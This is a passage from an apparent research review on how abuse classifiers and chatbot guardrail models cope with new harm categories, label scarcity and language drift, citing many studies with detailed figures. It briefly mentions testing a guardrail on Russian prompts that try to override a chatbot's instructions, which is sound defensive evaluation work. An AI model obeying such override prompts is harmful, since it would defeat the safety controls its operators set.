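The team began with ads that people had labeled offensive and searched for others with similar images or landing pages. People labeled several thousand of the resulting borderline cases, and a large model trained on those labels then labeled millions more to train a smaller, faster model. AUPRC more than doubled on a human-labeled test set. In a live trial, the new system showed over 80% fewer offensive pairs than the old one at the same false positive rate, as judged by another AI model. The new classifier also had a different design, so the gain can't be credited to the data alone. The method needs known offensive ads to start from, which a truly new category lacks.

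### A new rule with five examples

The experiments described so far added labels to categories that the classifier already covered. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested something closer to what a company faces when it adds a rule. They trained PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters, on four rules and then gave it five random examples of a fifth. They repeated this with each of the five rules as the new one.

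In the first dataset, the model rates an action in a given situation on a five-step scale from very bad to very good. Each rule covers one area of morality, such as harm or fairness. With no examples of the new rule, the model's F1 averaged 0.229 over the five rules. The best of seven standard ways of using the five examples reached 0.254.

Balashankar and colleagues then borrowed the 100 examples from the old rules that were most similar to the five new ones. In the simplest version, which measured similarity by shared words, the average rose to 0.374, compared with 0.242 for 100 old examples chosen at random. Borrowing 1,000 similar examples instead of 100 added only half a point. Because the similar and random sets of 100 came from the same source, comparing them gives some of the most direct evidence in the literature that the similarity of old labels can matter more than their number.

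A classifier trained on plenty of data for all five rules scored 0.532, so careful borrowing closed about half the gap between having no examples and having a normal supply.

The second dataset, of toxic comments on Wikipedia, was easier. Average AUC on the new rule rose from 0.73 with no examples to 0.79 with five examples and the best standard method, and to 0.90 with borrowed examples. The paper concludes that none of the standard methods improved on the original model, but that fits the moral judgments better than these figures. The 0.90 is also higher than the original classifier's 0.81 on the rules it was trained on, so this test can't show how much of a gap was left.

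Some of the toxicity rules were hardly new, since comments labeled obscene were often labeled insulting too. But threats overlapped very little with the other labels, and the score for threats reached 0.91.

With so few examples, the results depend heavily on which ones are used. In the moral judgments, the team deliberately picked the five examples closest to the old rules and used prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a short string of numbers to place in front of each input. F1 averaged 0.145, well below the score with no examples. Adding 100 similar old examples brought it back to 0.34. A company whose first five reports of a new harm happen to be unrepresentative could therefore get a worse classifier by using them alone than by using no examples.

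Hangya and Fraser (2023), in *How to Solve Few-Shot Abusive Content Detection Using the Data We Actually Have*, got a similar benefit from a much smaller model. They trained it on existing English datasets of abuse and then on four examples per label of a new task. Scores improved even for labels that none of the older datasets contained. The older data helped most when there were the fewest new examples, which is consistent with the theory that examples from other categories become less useful as a new category gets more of its own.

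Hangya and Fraser still consider a few new examples necessary, partly because datasets define the same term differently. For instance, one dataset counts profanity as offensive and another does not.

### Why 80 examples were enough elsewhere

Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion with the same PaLM model. They prompt-tuned it on 80 examples, half of them harmful, and it scored an F1 of 0.77 on offensive sentences that people had written to fool an earlier classifier. BERT, an older and far smaller model, scored 0.67 after training on 24,000 examples. Mozes and colleagues suggested that a small forum could build a classifier for its own policy within a day.

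The two results are compatible. Eighty examples is 16 times as many as five, and close to the roughly 100 that Balashankar and colleagues estimated prompt tuning needs. Deciding whether a sentence is offensive is also easier than placing an action on a five-step moral scale, and even five examples helped on the yes-or-no toxicity task.

The studies also measured success differently. Mozes and colleagues compared their classifier mainly with older models and human raters, while Balashankar and colleagues compared theirs with one that had a full supply of labels. By that stricter standard, 80 examples fell short too, with an F1 of 0.77 compared with 0.91 for 2,000 examples. Scores were lower on conversations with several turns, at 0.60 to 0.71 with 80 examples and 0.68 to 0.81 with 2,000.

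The figure of 80 also leaves out some of the labeled examples. In the tests on dialogue and news comments, the team used up to 500 more to choose which version of the trained prompt to keep. Forty of the 80 examples had to be harmful, and finding that many is easy in an existing dataset but slow for a rare new harm.

Model size made a large difference when labels were scarce. The smaller T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, scored 0.18 on the same sentences with 80 examples, mostly choosing the majority class. With 2,000 examples, it scored 0.91 and caught up with the larger model. General models have a similar advantage over trained classifiers when few labels are available.

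In one test, Mozes and colleagues used a task that had no earlier dataset. They had experts write 150 answers to controversial questions and label whether each was neutral, well explained and fair to several points of view. With 80 examples, PaLM reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.96, about the same as the human raters. The labels covered qualities of good answers rather than harms, and at most 70 answers were left for testing. Still, the result suggests that a new category need not be hard to classify, provided that experts can define it clearly enough to agree on the labels.

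### How many examples guardrail models need

Recent work has moved from online comments to guardrail models, which are language models that classify the prompts and replies of another AI system. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on random subsets of a public safety dataset, four of each size. Average F1 was 0.746 with 500 examples, 0.780 with 1,000, 0.828 with 2,500 and 0.840 with 5,000. Training on the full dataset raised it by only 0.001 more, to 0.841.

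The same Llama model scored 0.774 before any of this training. Five hundred examples made it worse on average, and 1,000 barely improved it.

Much of the steep early part of the curve seems to come from how long the model trained rather than how many labels it had. The standard recipe went through each subset five times, so larger subsets also meant more training. When the researchers went through 500 examples 50 times, F1 reached 0.828. Five passes over 5,000 examples involve the same 25,000 training items but ten times as many distinct examples, and F1 was only about 0.012 higher.

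Each example also included more than a label. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, had received the correct answer and explained why it was correct, and the Llama model learned from that explanation. Without explanations, even the full dataset produced only 0.832.

*PSRT* (2025) found a similar plateau. It trained guardrail models on between 2,500 and 40,000 examples and tested them on four public benchmarks, one of them from Markov and colleagues. Performance did not improve significantly beyond 2,500 or 5,000 examples.

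Both studies pooled many categories and tested harms that public datasets have covered for years, so 5,000 is not a reliable estimate of how many labels a new harm category needs. A random set of 5,000 examples might include hundreds of insults and only two cases of a rarer harm, and the average F1 would hardly change if the model missed both.

More labels for familiar harms also soon help little with unfamiliar rules. Sreedhar and colleagues tested their models on custom policies, some of which contradicted the rules in the training data. Average F1 rose from 0.788 to 0.864 with 500 examples, but only to 0.878 with the full dataset.

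Li and colleagues, who work on Google's ad policy classifiers, use new examples without retraining. Their system retrieves relevant examples and shows them to a language model along with the ad it has to judge. They report that this lets Google enforce rules against a new pattern of violations within days. People still have to find and label the first cases, but the labels can take effect as soon as the system can retrieve them.

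Small training sets are now common for guardrail models, although their reported sizes can leave out safety data from earlier training. *UniGuard* (2026) uses 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions. But it starts from Qwen3Guard, an existing guardrail model, so the 1,000 cases are in addition to all the safety data used to train Qwen3Guard.

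*StepGuard* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents, uses 7,000 examples, half of them unsafe, spread over eight sources of risk, for an average of about 440 unsafe examples per source.

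## Tests of older abuse classifiers on new kinds of abuse

The experiments above changed the labels but used mostly familiar harms, whereas the COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test old classifiers on a new kind of abuse with the labels unchanged. Many abuse classifiers had finished training by early 2020, when people began writing abuse about a disease that none of the training data mentioned. Researchers therefore knew when the new abuse began and which classifiers had been trained before it.

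### Anti-Asian abuse during the pandemic

In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) trained RoBERTa classifiers on two large pre-pandemic abuse datasets, one of Wikipedia comments and one of tweets. They tested the classifiers on two sets of pandemic tweets, in which the harm was hatred or hostility toward Asian people. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on the pandemic tweets.

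The two test sets differ in how explicit the abuse is. The researchers counted an abusive tweet as explicit if it contained profanity, insults or rudeness that a reader could recognize as abusive without knowing about the pandemic. They counted the rest as implicit, including a tweet insisting that the disease was "wuhanvirus" and not COVID-19. In one set, 85% of the abusive tweets were explicit, compared with 8% in a sample from the other.

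| Training data | Examples | F1, mostly implicit set | F1, mostly explicit set | AUC, mostly implicit set | AUC, mostly explicit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic tweets, mostly implicit | 16,000 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Pandemic tweets, mostly explicit | 2,319 | 0.62 | not tested | 0.86 | not tested |
| Older tweets | 62,103 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Older Wikipedia comments | 43,737 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

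On the mostly explicit set, the older classifiers had about the same F1 scores as the one trained on pandemic abuse, but they did far worse on the mostly implicit set. The Wikipedia classifier caught 78% of the abusive tweets in the first set and only 21% in the second. The newness of the abuse therefore seems to have hurt the older classifiers' performance mainly when the abuse was implicit.

The tie on explicit abuse overstates how well the Wikipedia classifier did. Abusive tweets made up 43% of that set, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.60. The published precision and recall imply that the Wikipedia classifier flagged about 38% of the harmless tweets, compared with about 13% for the classifier trained on pandemic abuse. The definitions probably contributed to this gap, because a rude or offensive tweet could count as harmless in the pandemic sets if it wasn't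 hate speech against Asian people, while the Wikipedia labels treated a much wider range of rudeness as abuse. Measured by AUC, the older classifiers were somewhat behind on explicit abuse and much further behind on implicit abuse.

It is also hard to separate the effect of abuse being implicit from the effect of it being new in this study. The researchers counted a tweet as implicit if nobody could recognize it as abusive without knowing about the pandemic, so a classifier trained before the pandemic was bound to have trouble with many of these tweets. It might have done better on implicit abuse of a long-established kind.

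### What 2,319 new examples were worth

The classifier trained on 2,319 pandemic tweets scored 0.62 on the mostly implicit set, while the one trained on 43,737 Wikipedia comments scored 0.27. The top score was 0.74, but the classifier that reached it had trained on tweets from the same collection as the test, so it makes a less fair comparison. The pandemic set contained roughly 1,000 abusive examples and the Wikipedia set more than 7,000, so neither the size of the training set nor its number of abusive examples can explain the pandemic classifier's higher score.

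Most of the abuse in the smaller set was explicit, so its advantage probably came from its subject and vocabulary. Nejadgholi and colleagues listed the 100 most common words in the abusive part of each collection. The two pandemic lists shared 50 words, about a third of them related to COVID-19. The Wikipedia list shared only 15 words with the list from the mostly implicit set, all ordinary ones such as "people" and "want". The definitions of the harm were also more similar in the two pandemic collections, which would have helped.

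Adding more old examples helped little. A classifier trained only on the explicitly toxic part of the Wikipedia data, with 1,294 abusive examples, had an AUC of 0.58 on the mostly implicit set. Training on the full collection, with about 35,000 more comments, raised the AUC to 0.64.

To examine what the classifiers had learned, the researchers averaged a classifier's internal representations of a few example tweets. They then checked how often shifting other tweets' representations slightly in that direction raised their abuse scores. With explicit anti-Asian abuse as the example, the shift raised the Wikipedia classifier's scores 96% of the time on average, but it almost never did with implicit examples from the mostly implicit set.

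The same technique offered a way to choose new examples to label. The team replaced one of several explicit examples with an unlabeled tweet and measured how much the effect weakened. A large drop suggested that the tweet wasn't explicitly abusive. Active learning usually selects examples on which a classifier has low confidence, but low confidence was a poor guide to the abuse these classifiers missed, because they were about as confident on implicit abuse as on explicit abuse.

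Adding 3,000 tweets chosen by the new method raised the Wikipedia classifier's F1 on the mostly implicit set from 0.27 to 0.61, while its F1 on Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.82. Adding 4,000 tweets chosen by low confidence raised F1 on the mostly implicit set to 0.54 and lowered it on Wikipedia comments to 0.79. The researchers used the test results to pick the best number of tweets to add for each method, so these scores are probably a little too high.

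A classifier trained on the Wikipedia data plus all 16,000 pandemic tweets scored 0.58, well below the 0.74 for one trained on the tweets alone. Ben-David and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of loss once a category has enough labels of its own. The differing definitions would make the loss worse.

### A commercial detector on pandemic tweets

Nghiem and Morstatter (2021), in *Stop Asian Hate!*, reached a similar conclusion about Perspective API, a classifier already in wide use. They collected 3,000 tweets from July to December 2020, using anti-Asian and anti-Black phrases to find enough abuse, and had three people label each one. Perspective API missed most of the tweets labeled hateful or abusive, even at a threshold of 0.5, which flags more tweets than the 0.7 its developers suggested. It missed hateful tweets more often than abusive ones, which were defined by strong rudeness or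 profanity. It also rated about 16% of the tweets labeled normal as toxic.

The paper says this abuse often eludes "established approaches", but Perspective was the only such system it tested. It also didn't test Perspective on older hate speech, so it doesn't measure how much worse Perspective did because the abuse was new.

Some of the difficulty was that the tweets were hard to judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement was 0.41 on whether a tweet was normal, abusive or hateful. All three agreed on only 10% of the tweets that ended up labeled abusive. When Nghiem and Morstatter trained their own models on 2,400 of these tweets, even the best one had an F1 of only 0.50 on hate. Those models had labels from the right months and subject, so newness can't account for all of Perspective's misses.

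### Gradual and abrupt drift

Drift, which can affect the correct labels as well as the content, is gradual when small changes add up, as slang and the subjects in the news shift from month to month. It is abrupt when an event changes what people write about within weeks. (Spam filters and malware detectors face drift too, mostly because attackers deliberately change their methods.)

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured both kinds in reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper from November 2018 to June 2020. Moderators had accepted or rejected each comment before publication. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on an equal number drawn from the whole period, then tested both on the same comments from the last eight months.

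The classifier trained on the whole period had an F1 of 0.632, and the older one had an F1 of 0.590. The gap between them grew from 0.038 in November 2019 to 0.117 in March 2020, as the pandemic came to dominate the news. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. Both classifiers got worse over the eight months, possibly because the later comments were harder to classify. The widening gap is better evidence of drift than this shared decline, because harder comments would affect both classifiers.

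The team also divided the data into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on about 5,000 comments from each, and tested it on the others. Classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 when tested on later comments, but little or nothing when tested on earlier ones. Justen and colleagues suggest the difference arises because news coverage builds on older stories, so later comments still contain much of the earlier vocabulary.

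These losses may be larger than they would be for a current system. The classifiers relied on 3,000 common words and two-word phrases, so a word missing from the training comments gave them no information. A pretrained language model may be able to infer something from the rest of the sentence. The moderators may also have changed what they rejected during the pandemic, which would lower the performance of even a classifier that interpreted every new word correctly.

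*Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020), an Italian study cited by Justen and colleagues, reports that two models lost 0.227 and 0.284 points of F1 within six months. One was a classifier built on AlBERTo, a language model for Italian tweets, and the other was a simpler support vector machine. The researchers trained both on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 about immigrants, Muslims and Roma, then tested them on about 2,000 tweets a month from September 2018 to February 2019.

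| AlBERTo, trained on 2015–2017 tweets | September 2018 | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful share of test tweets | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall | 0.535 | 0.707 |
| Precision | 0.600 | 0.218 |
| F1 | 0.557 | 0.330 |

Most or all of the loss could come from the falling share of hateful tweets, though researchers still cite this result as a sign that hate classifiers decay quickly. If both models had kept their September recall and false positive rates, with only 8.6% of tweets hateful, F1 would still have fallen to about 0.32 for AlBERTo and 0.25 for the support vector machine. The measured scores were 0.330 and 0.256. By February, AlBERTo was catching more hate and flagging more harmless tweets, but the two changes roughly cancel out in F1.

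The labels may also have drifted. Florio and colleagues suggest that the share of tweets labeled as hate fell partly because annotators judged 2019 tweets using guidelines with examples from earlier years.

A comparison within a single month avoids the problem of the changing share. On the February tweets, AlBERTo scored 0.429 after training on about 10,000 tweets from the previous five months, 0.330 after training on the 11,000 older ones, and 0.407 after training on both sets. On the October tweets, training on 2,000 tweets from September worked about as well as training on the 11,000 older ones. Recent labels were more useful, but changes in language may not be the reason, because the older training tweets were cut off at 140 characters, while the recent ones and the test tweets were complete.

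Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, controlled for the changing shares by giving every year the same mix of labels. They trained classifiers on one year and tested them on others, using three datasets that covered between 6 and 19 years. Performance still fell as the gap between the years grew, so some of the decay is probably real. However, the classifiers judged opinions and sentiment on social media and predicted book review ratings, and none of these tasks involved abuse.

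The decline was smaller for book reviews, where language is more stable, than for social media. Abuse research relies heavily on Twitter, so it may overstate how quickly a classifier's performance would decline on platforms where language changes more slowly. The studies of drift in abuse described here also cover only a few languages, and a year of change in Italian tweets about immigration may be a poor guide to change in other languages or on other subjects.

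### Twenty language models

Large language models are trained on far more text than these classifiers, including a lot of recent slang, so they might cope better with changes in abuse. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and moderation tools on English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 in *Hatevolution*. They gave the general models no labeled examples and asked them whether each text was respectful or toxic.

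OpenAI's GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 on data from 2017 to 0.60 on data from 2022. Most of the other models were also worse at detecting hateful posts in the later data, and better at recognizing harmless ones. The researchers suspect that the models rely too much on older meanings of words. For example, "gammon" means ham but has also become a political insult in Britain.

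The share of hateful posts seems to have changed here too. One small model detected no hate in any year, and its F1 on harmless posts was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022. A model that labeled every post harmless would get those scores if about half the posts were hateful in 2017 and 29% in 2022. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 recall and false positive rate, the change in share alone would have lowered its F1 on hateful posts to about 0.63. The remaining loss is small and could have several causes.

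A second experiment is more convincing because it used pairs of sentences. In each of 341 pairs, the second sentence replaced one word of the first with a recently coined word, such as "doomscrolling", or a new use of an old one, without changing the meaning. A model that handles the new word correctly should give both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 models labeled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4%, and some smaller and older models were more consistent. Perspective API did so in only 2.9% and also had the highest F1, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences.

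Some new insults are harder to spot because they reuse existing words. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 English terms that have both harmless and derogatory meanings, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". Banning the word "snowflake" would also block comments about the weather, so a classifier has to learn from the context. The paper doesn't test any classifiers on the list.

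Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared their rankings with those from four standard hate speech benchmarks that don't account for dates. The models that did best on the benchmarks were not reliably the best on the Reddit posts or the new words. The correlations between the rankings were mostly negative, but with so few models the margins of error were wide, and all of them included zero. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle changing language well, but the study doesn't show that it predicts worse performance.

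GPT-4o was better than most of the models but still had the same problem. The models' training data may have covered much of the new language, since every training cutoff the developers disclosed was September 2021 or later.

### Implicit hate with labels from the right years

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), a more recent study that includes GPT-5, helps check whether implicit abuse is hard to detect because it is new. Bokaei and colleagues had three native speakers label 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 from each year from 2013 to 2022, then tested models on each year separately.

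With no labeled examples, GPT-5 had an average F1 of 0.68 over hateful and harmless tweets. LLaMA-3, a much smaller model, reached 0.79 after training on labeled tweets from every year. GPT-5 did worst on tweets from 2013 to 2017 and best on those from 2022, whereas an outdated classifier does worse on newer tweets.

Another version of LLaMA-3, trained on a separate set of tweets from 2020 to early 2023, scored 0.88 on tweets from 2022 and 0.58 on tweets from 2013. Most of this drop must have a cause other than the time gap between training and test tweets, because the version trained on labels from every year also fell, from 0.90 to 0.64. Hateful tweets were scarcer in the early years, and the vocabulary was more varied.

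The difference between explicit and implicit hate was much larger than any difference between years. When trained on labels from every year, LLaMA-3 and a similar model both had an F1 of about 0.84 on explicit hate but below 0.07 on implicit hate. Their training tweets came from the same years as the test tweets and were collected in the same way and labeled by the same people, so newness can't explain the low scores on implicit hate.

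A shortage of labels might explain the difficulty with implicit abuse. Only 7% of the hateful tweets were implicit, or roughly 170 training examples. The pandemic classifier that scored 0.74 on a mostly implicit set had nearly 3,000. That suggests a classifier can learn implicit abuse from enough examples, at least when people express it with recognizable new words such as "chinavirus".

Much of the Persian hate had no such words. Almost half of the implicit tweets depended on a cultural or historical reference. In one, the writer asks some clerics what color of rope they would prefer, which is a call to hang them. The models did worst on these tweets. GPT-5 missed less of the implicit hate but wrongly flagged harmless metaphors. The annotators also disagreed most about these references, partly because they didn't all recognize the same allusions. More labels would therefore help less than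 one would expect from the numbers, unless the labelers recognized the references.

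## Tests of chatbot guardrail models on unfamiliar harm categories

The classifiers in those tests mostly screened posts written for other people, whereas guardrail models screen conversations with chatbots. Because most guardrail models start from a pretrained language model, they might perform better on a harm for which they have no labeled examples. Researchers have tested this by removing topics from a guardrail model's training data and by changing the rules it applies. Removing a topic usually hurt performance only a little, but changing the rules often hurt it a lot.

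### Fixed lists and written policies

Developers train some guardrail models on prompts and replies labeled under a fixed list of harm categories, and the definitions become part of the model. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, count 14 categories in Meta's Llama Guard and six in Google's ShieldGemma. Users of Llama Guard can switch a category off, but changing the structure of the list requires retraining.

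Guardrail models can be small and fast. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes one for Russian and English that takes a median of 14.3 milliseconds per judgment. Its training data includes about 35,000 unsafe examples sorted into 14 harm categories. The team used the categories to balance and test the data, but the model answers only "safe" or "unsafe".

Other guardrail models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the research model DynaGuard, take a developer's written rules as input with each conversation and check whether the conversation breaks any of them. A company that wants to forbid something new can add a rule and start enforcing it the same day.

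Reading a policy takes time, especially if the model reasons about it in writing before answering. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, built a guardrail that replaces most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps. It ran about 11 times as fast as a general model of the same size that wrote out all its reasoning.

In practice the two designs overlap. Llama Guard also receives its categories as text, so a developer can give it different ones, but it may keep applying the categories it was trained on. Testing is needed to determine whether a guardrail follows the policy it is given.

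### Removing topics from the training data

Islam and Surdeanu (2026) ran a simple version of the removal test in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They trained a small guardrail on WildGuardMix, a public dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, with the unsafe ones sorted by topic. Then they deleted all training examples from four randomly chosen topics and trained the guardrail again.

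| Topic | F1, trained on all topics | F1, four topics removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 0.873 | 0.622 |
| False or misleading information | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 0.899 | 0.889 |
| Violence and physical harm | 0.987 | 1.000 |

Performance dropped noticeably only on copyright. The other three topics still scored higher with no training examples than social stereotypes and discrimination did with a full set (0.774).

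The test was probably very small. WildGuardMix assigns these topics to unsafe prompts, so each topic's test may have contained no safe ones. If so, the copyright scores mean that recall fell from about 77% to 45%. That would fit a test of 31 prompts in which the guardrail caught 24 after full training and 14 after the removal. For the other topics, the changes could amount to a single prompt or none. By the rule of three, a guardrail that catches all of 40 violent prompts might still miss 7% or 8% of violent prompts in general, so a moderate lag could easily have gone unnoticed.

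A guardrail that flagged everything would also score well on a test with only unsafe prompts. The fully trained version doesn't seem to do that. When Islam and Surdeanu gave it harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, it flagged only 5.6% of them.

Moving to another dataset hurt performance more than removing a topic. A larger version of the guardrail, trained on WildGuardMix, had an F1 of 0.816 on Aegis 2.0 and 0.617 on ToxicChat. Versions trained on those datasets scored 0.875 and 0.786, respectively. The datasets differ in style, in their mix of harms and in what they count as unsafe, and any of these could explain the gap. One version flagged far too much of ToxicChat even after training on it, and a better threshold raised its F1 from 0.674 to 0.75.

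Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, removed whole lists of categories at once. Their system represents a request and the chatbot's reply as a vector z of length 1 in a space with 256 dimensions. It also turns the text of each policy p into eight directions in the same space, which form the columns of a matrix U. The match between the reply and the policy is

e(p) = ‖Uᵀz‖²

The match is 0 if the vector has no component along the policy's directions and 1 if it lies entirely within them. In this test, a reply's unsafe score was its highest match with any policy.

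Bei and colleagues used five public datasets containing 77 policies in total. For each dataset, they trained the system on the other four, deleted the fifth's policies, and tested it on the fifth's examples. AUC averaged 0.930, compared with 0.958 when the system trained on all five. This means the system ranked a harmful and a harmless reply in the wrong order 7% of the time instead of about 4%.

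That is a modest loss for a system that had no labels or written rules for the dataset it was judging. But Bei and colleagues caution that the same threshold may not suit every dataset, so a company would probably need some labeled examples of the new harm to choose one.

### Why "unsafe" is easier than a category name

Both removal tests covered only whether content was unsafe, but a company often also needs to know which rule it broke. It may want to send prompts about suicide to a crisis line and prompts about fraud to an investigator. It also can't count cases of a new harm if its classifier labels them as an old one.

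Bei and colleagues added the Aegis 2.0 policies to a system that had no labels from that dataset and measured how well it detected unsafe replies and named the rules they broke. Detection immediately reached 92% of the level of a fully trained system. They scored rule naming by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right rules are ranked near the top. That score started at only 0.271 and rose to 93% of the fully trained level with 50 labeled examples per policy.

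The formula helps explain the difference. A reply gets a high unsafe score if it strongly matches any policy. Suppose a company adds a rule against fake charity appeals to a system that already has one against fake shops. An appeal may match the old rule well enough for the system to flag it. To name the right rule, the system has to match the appeal more strongly to the new rule than to the old one, but it has no examples showing the boundary between them.

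Islam and Surdeanu's guardrail had an even easier task, because removing a topic didn't change its two possible answers. It could call a prompt about fraud unsafe based on what it had learned from prompts about other crimes. So a new category may seem to work well at launch because older categories are catching the harm. If the company later relaxed an older rule, it might find that the new category catches less than it seemed to.

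### How new is a withheld topic?

A model keeps what it learned about a topic in pretraining even when the topic's labels are removed. Islam and Surdeanu built their guardrail on DeBERTa, a language model trained on general text, and Bei and colleagues built theirs on Qwen2.5, a much larger one. People have written about fraud and violence for centuries, so the pretraining text for both models almost certainly included a good deal about both subjects. Removal tests therefore measure how missing labels affect the classification of harms that are already well documented. They are a better guide for a company that decides to ban a long-known harm than for one facing a newly invented scam.

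The remaining labels can also cover much of the withheld topic. WildGuardMix has two misinformation topics, one for spreading false information and one for causing material harm by spreading it. Islam and Surdeanu removed only the first from the training data, so it isn't surprising that the score for false information stayed at 0.989. The dataset has no other topic that overlaps with copyright in this way.

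Copyright prompts may also contain fewer telltale words. The guardrail highlights the words that make a prompt unsafe, and even with full training it did this worse for copyright than for any other topic. A request for the full text of a novel is worded much like a request for a summary. The drop for copyright could therefore come from the lack of a similar topic, the lack of telltale words, or both.

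PolicyMem's five datasets probably overlap in much the same way. Two of them, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, come from overlapping teams, and general-purpose safety datasets tend to cover the same common harms. Bei and colleagues also prove a guarantee for policies the system has never seen, but it is useful only when the new policy's directions are close to those of an old one. Similarly, in Ben-David and colleagues' result, the upper limit on error rises with the distance between old and new data.

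Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, ran a similar test on image guardrails, using eight categories they describe as new to their SafeVision model: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. Each model got a written definition of the category and four text examples. SafeVision did about as well as two general models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, and much better than two specialized guardrails. But its training data already had a category for weapons and substance abuse, which would include guns and cocaine, and another for disasters and emergencies, which might include fire. Gambling and cults are therefore better tests of how the model handles new categories.

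Accidental overlap between training and test examples is another problem. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 99.9% of a set of Russian prompts that try to override a chatbot's instructions, but Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 27.1% of the set overlapped with their training data. Few developers publish a check for such overlap, and without one it is hard to know how unfamiliar a test was.

### Large gaps between categories

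Benchmarks that report each category separately show much larger differences than the removal tests do. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrail models on rules from more than 150 policy documents, including social networks' rules, companies' conduct codes and European laws. Language models wrote the more than 100,000 examples. The set pairs violations with harmless examples on the same topic, so about half of it is harmful.

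Under Instagram's rules, the 19 models had an average F1 of 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. On a balanced set, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667 and flagging at random half the time gives 0.5. The models were therefore not especially good even at hate speech, and most of them must have missed a large majority of the identity misrepresentation cases. Across all social media, their precision averaged 0.701 and their recall 0.479, so missed harm was a bigger problem than false alarms.

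Kang and colleagues infer from the uneven scores that developers have underrepresented some risks in training. That is plausible, since many more people have labeled hate speech than identity misrepresentation. But identity misrepresentation is an old harm, so newness can't explain its low score. It may be hard to detect from text alone, because a message from someone pretending to be a bank can look just like a message from the bank. If so, more labels would help only a little. Some of the supposed violations may also be unconvincing, because language models wrote the examples.

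The European laws allow a rough comparison between older and newer rules. The best F1 score on rules from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 privacy law, was 0.817. On the EU's 2024 AI Act, the best was 0.679, barely better than flagging everything. IBM's Granite Guardian, which got that score, caught 79% of the violations, but if half the test examples were violations, it also flagged about 54% of the harmless ones.

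This fits the idea that guardrails lag on new categories, but the AI Act also covers practices that are hard to define, such as subliminal manipulation. The models also did better on some unusual subjects than on others. The same Granite model had an F1 of 0.904 on finance, which general lists of harms often leave out.

F1 can also rank a guardrail that flags at random above one that rarely flags anything. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, scored between 0.46 and 0.52 in every domain, about what random flagging would score. Its average of 0.485 was higher than the 0.423 of the 8-billion-parameter version, which did much better on social media and cybersecurity but caught few violations in several other domains. Kang and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't always better, but this comparison is weak evidence for that.

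A guardrail model's weak categories can improve quickly across versions. Average F1 over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 with the first version of Llama Guard to 0.605 with the fourth. F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045, which is close to no detection, to 0.692. Meta changed both the training data and the underlying language model between these versions, so the gains can't be attributed to new labels alone.

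The score on hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. Kang and colleagues warn that performance on common harms may fall as developers add coverage of others. But the loss can be small. Bei and colleagues added five lists of policies to their system one after another, retraining each time on a mixture of new and old examples. By the end, performance on the first four lists had fallen by only 1.6% on average.

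### When the policy changes

A company sometimes changes its rules on a familiar subject instead of adding a new one. Piao and colleagues tested this with about 60 pairs of images. They made each pair by using an image editor to turn an unsafe picture into a safe one, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. People then labeled every image under five policies. The most permissive allows everything in the set, and the strictest forbids even a picture of a kiss.

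The team trained Qwen2.5-VL, a general image model, on labels from one policy at a time. The table shows its F1 score under two of the policies. The model received the relevant policy text in every test.

| Training labels | Test on a mainstream policy | Test on the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 0.703 |
| From the mainstream policy | 0.737 | 0.584 |
| From the strictest policy | 0.730 | 0.844 |

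Labels from the mainstream policy improved the score on that policy by only 0.03, presumably because most of the policy's assumptions were already built into the model. Labels from the strictest policy improved the score on that policy by 0.14. Under the strictest policy, 59% of the images are unsafe, so flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.74. Piao and colleagues also tested 11 models that had not been trained on this policy, including several guardrails, and none reached 0.74. Written rules were a poor substitute for labels when the rules contradicted what most people consider harmful.

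Training on one policy can also hurt performance on another, as the 0.584 in the table shows. In one extreme case, a model trained on the most permissive policy learned to label everything safe. Training on the strictest policy lowered scores on the two most permissive ones from 0.475 to 0.407 and from 0.206 to 0.192. Piao and colleagues describe these drops as severe, but the model's scores were nearly as low before training.

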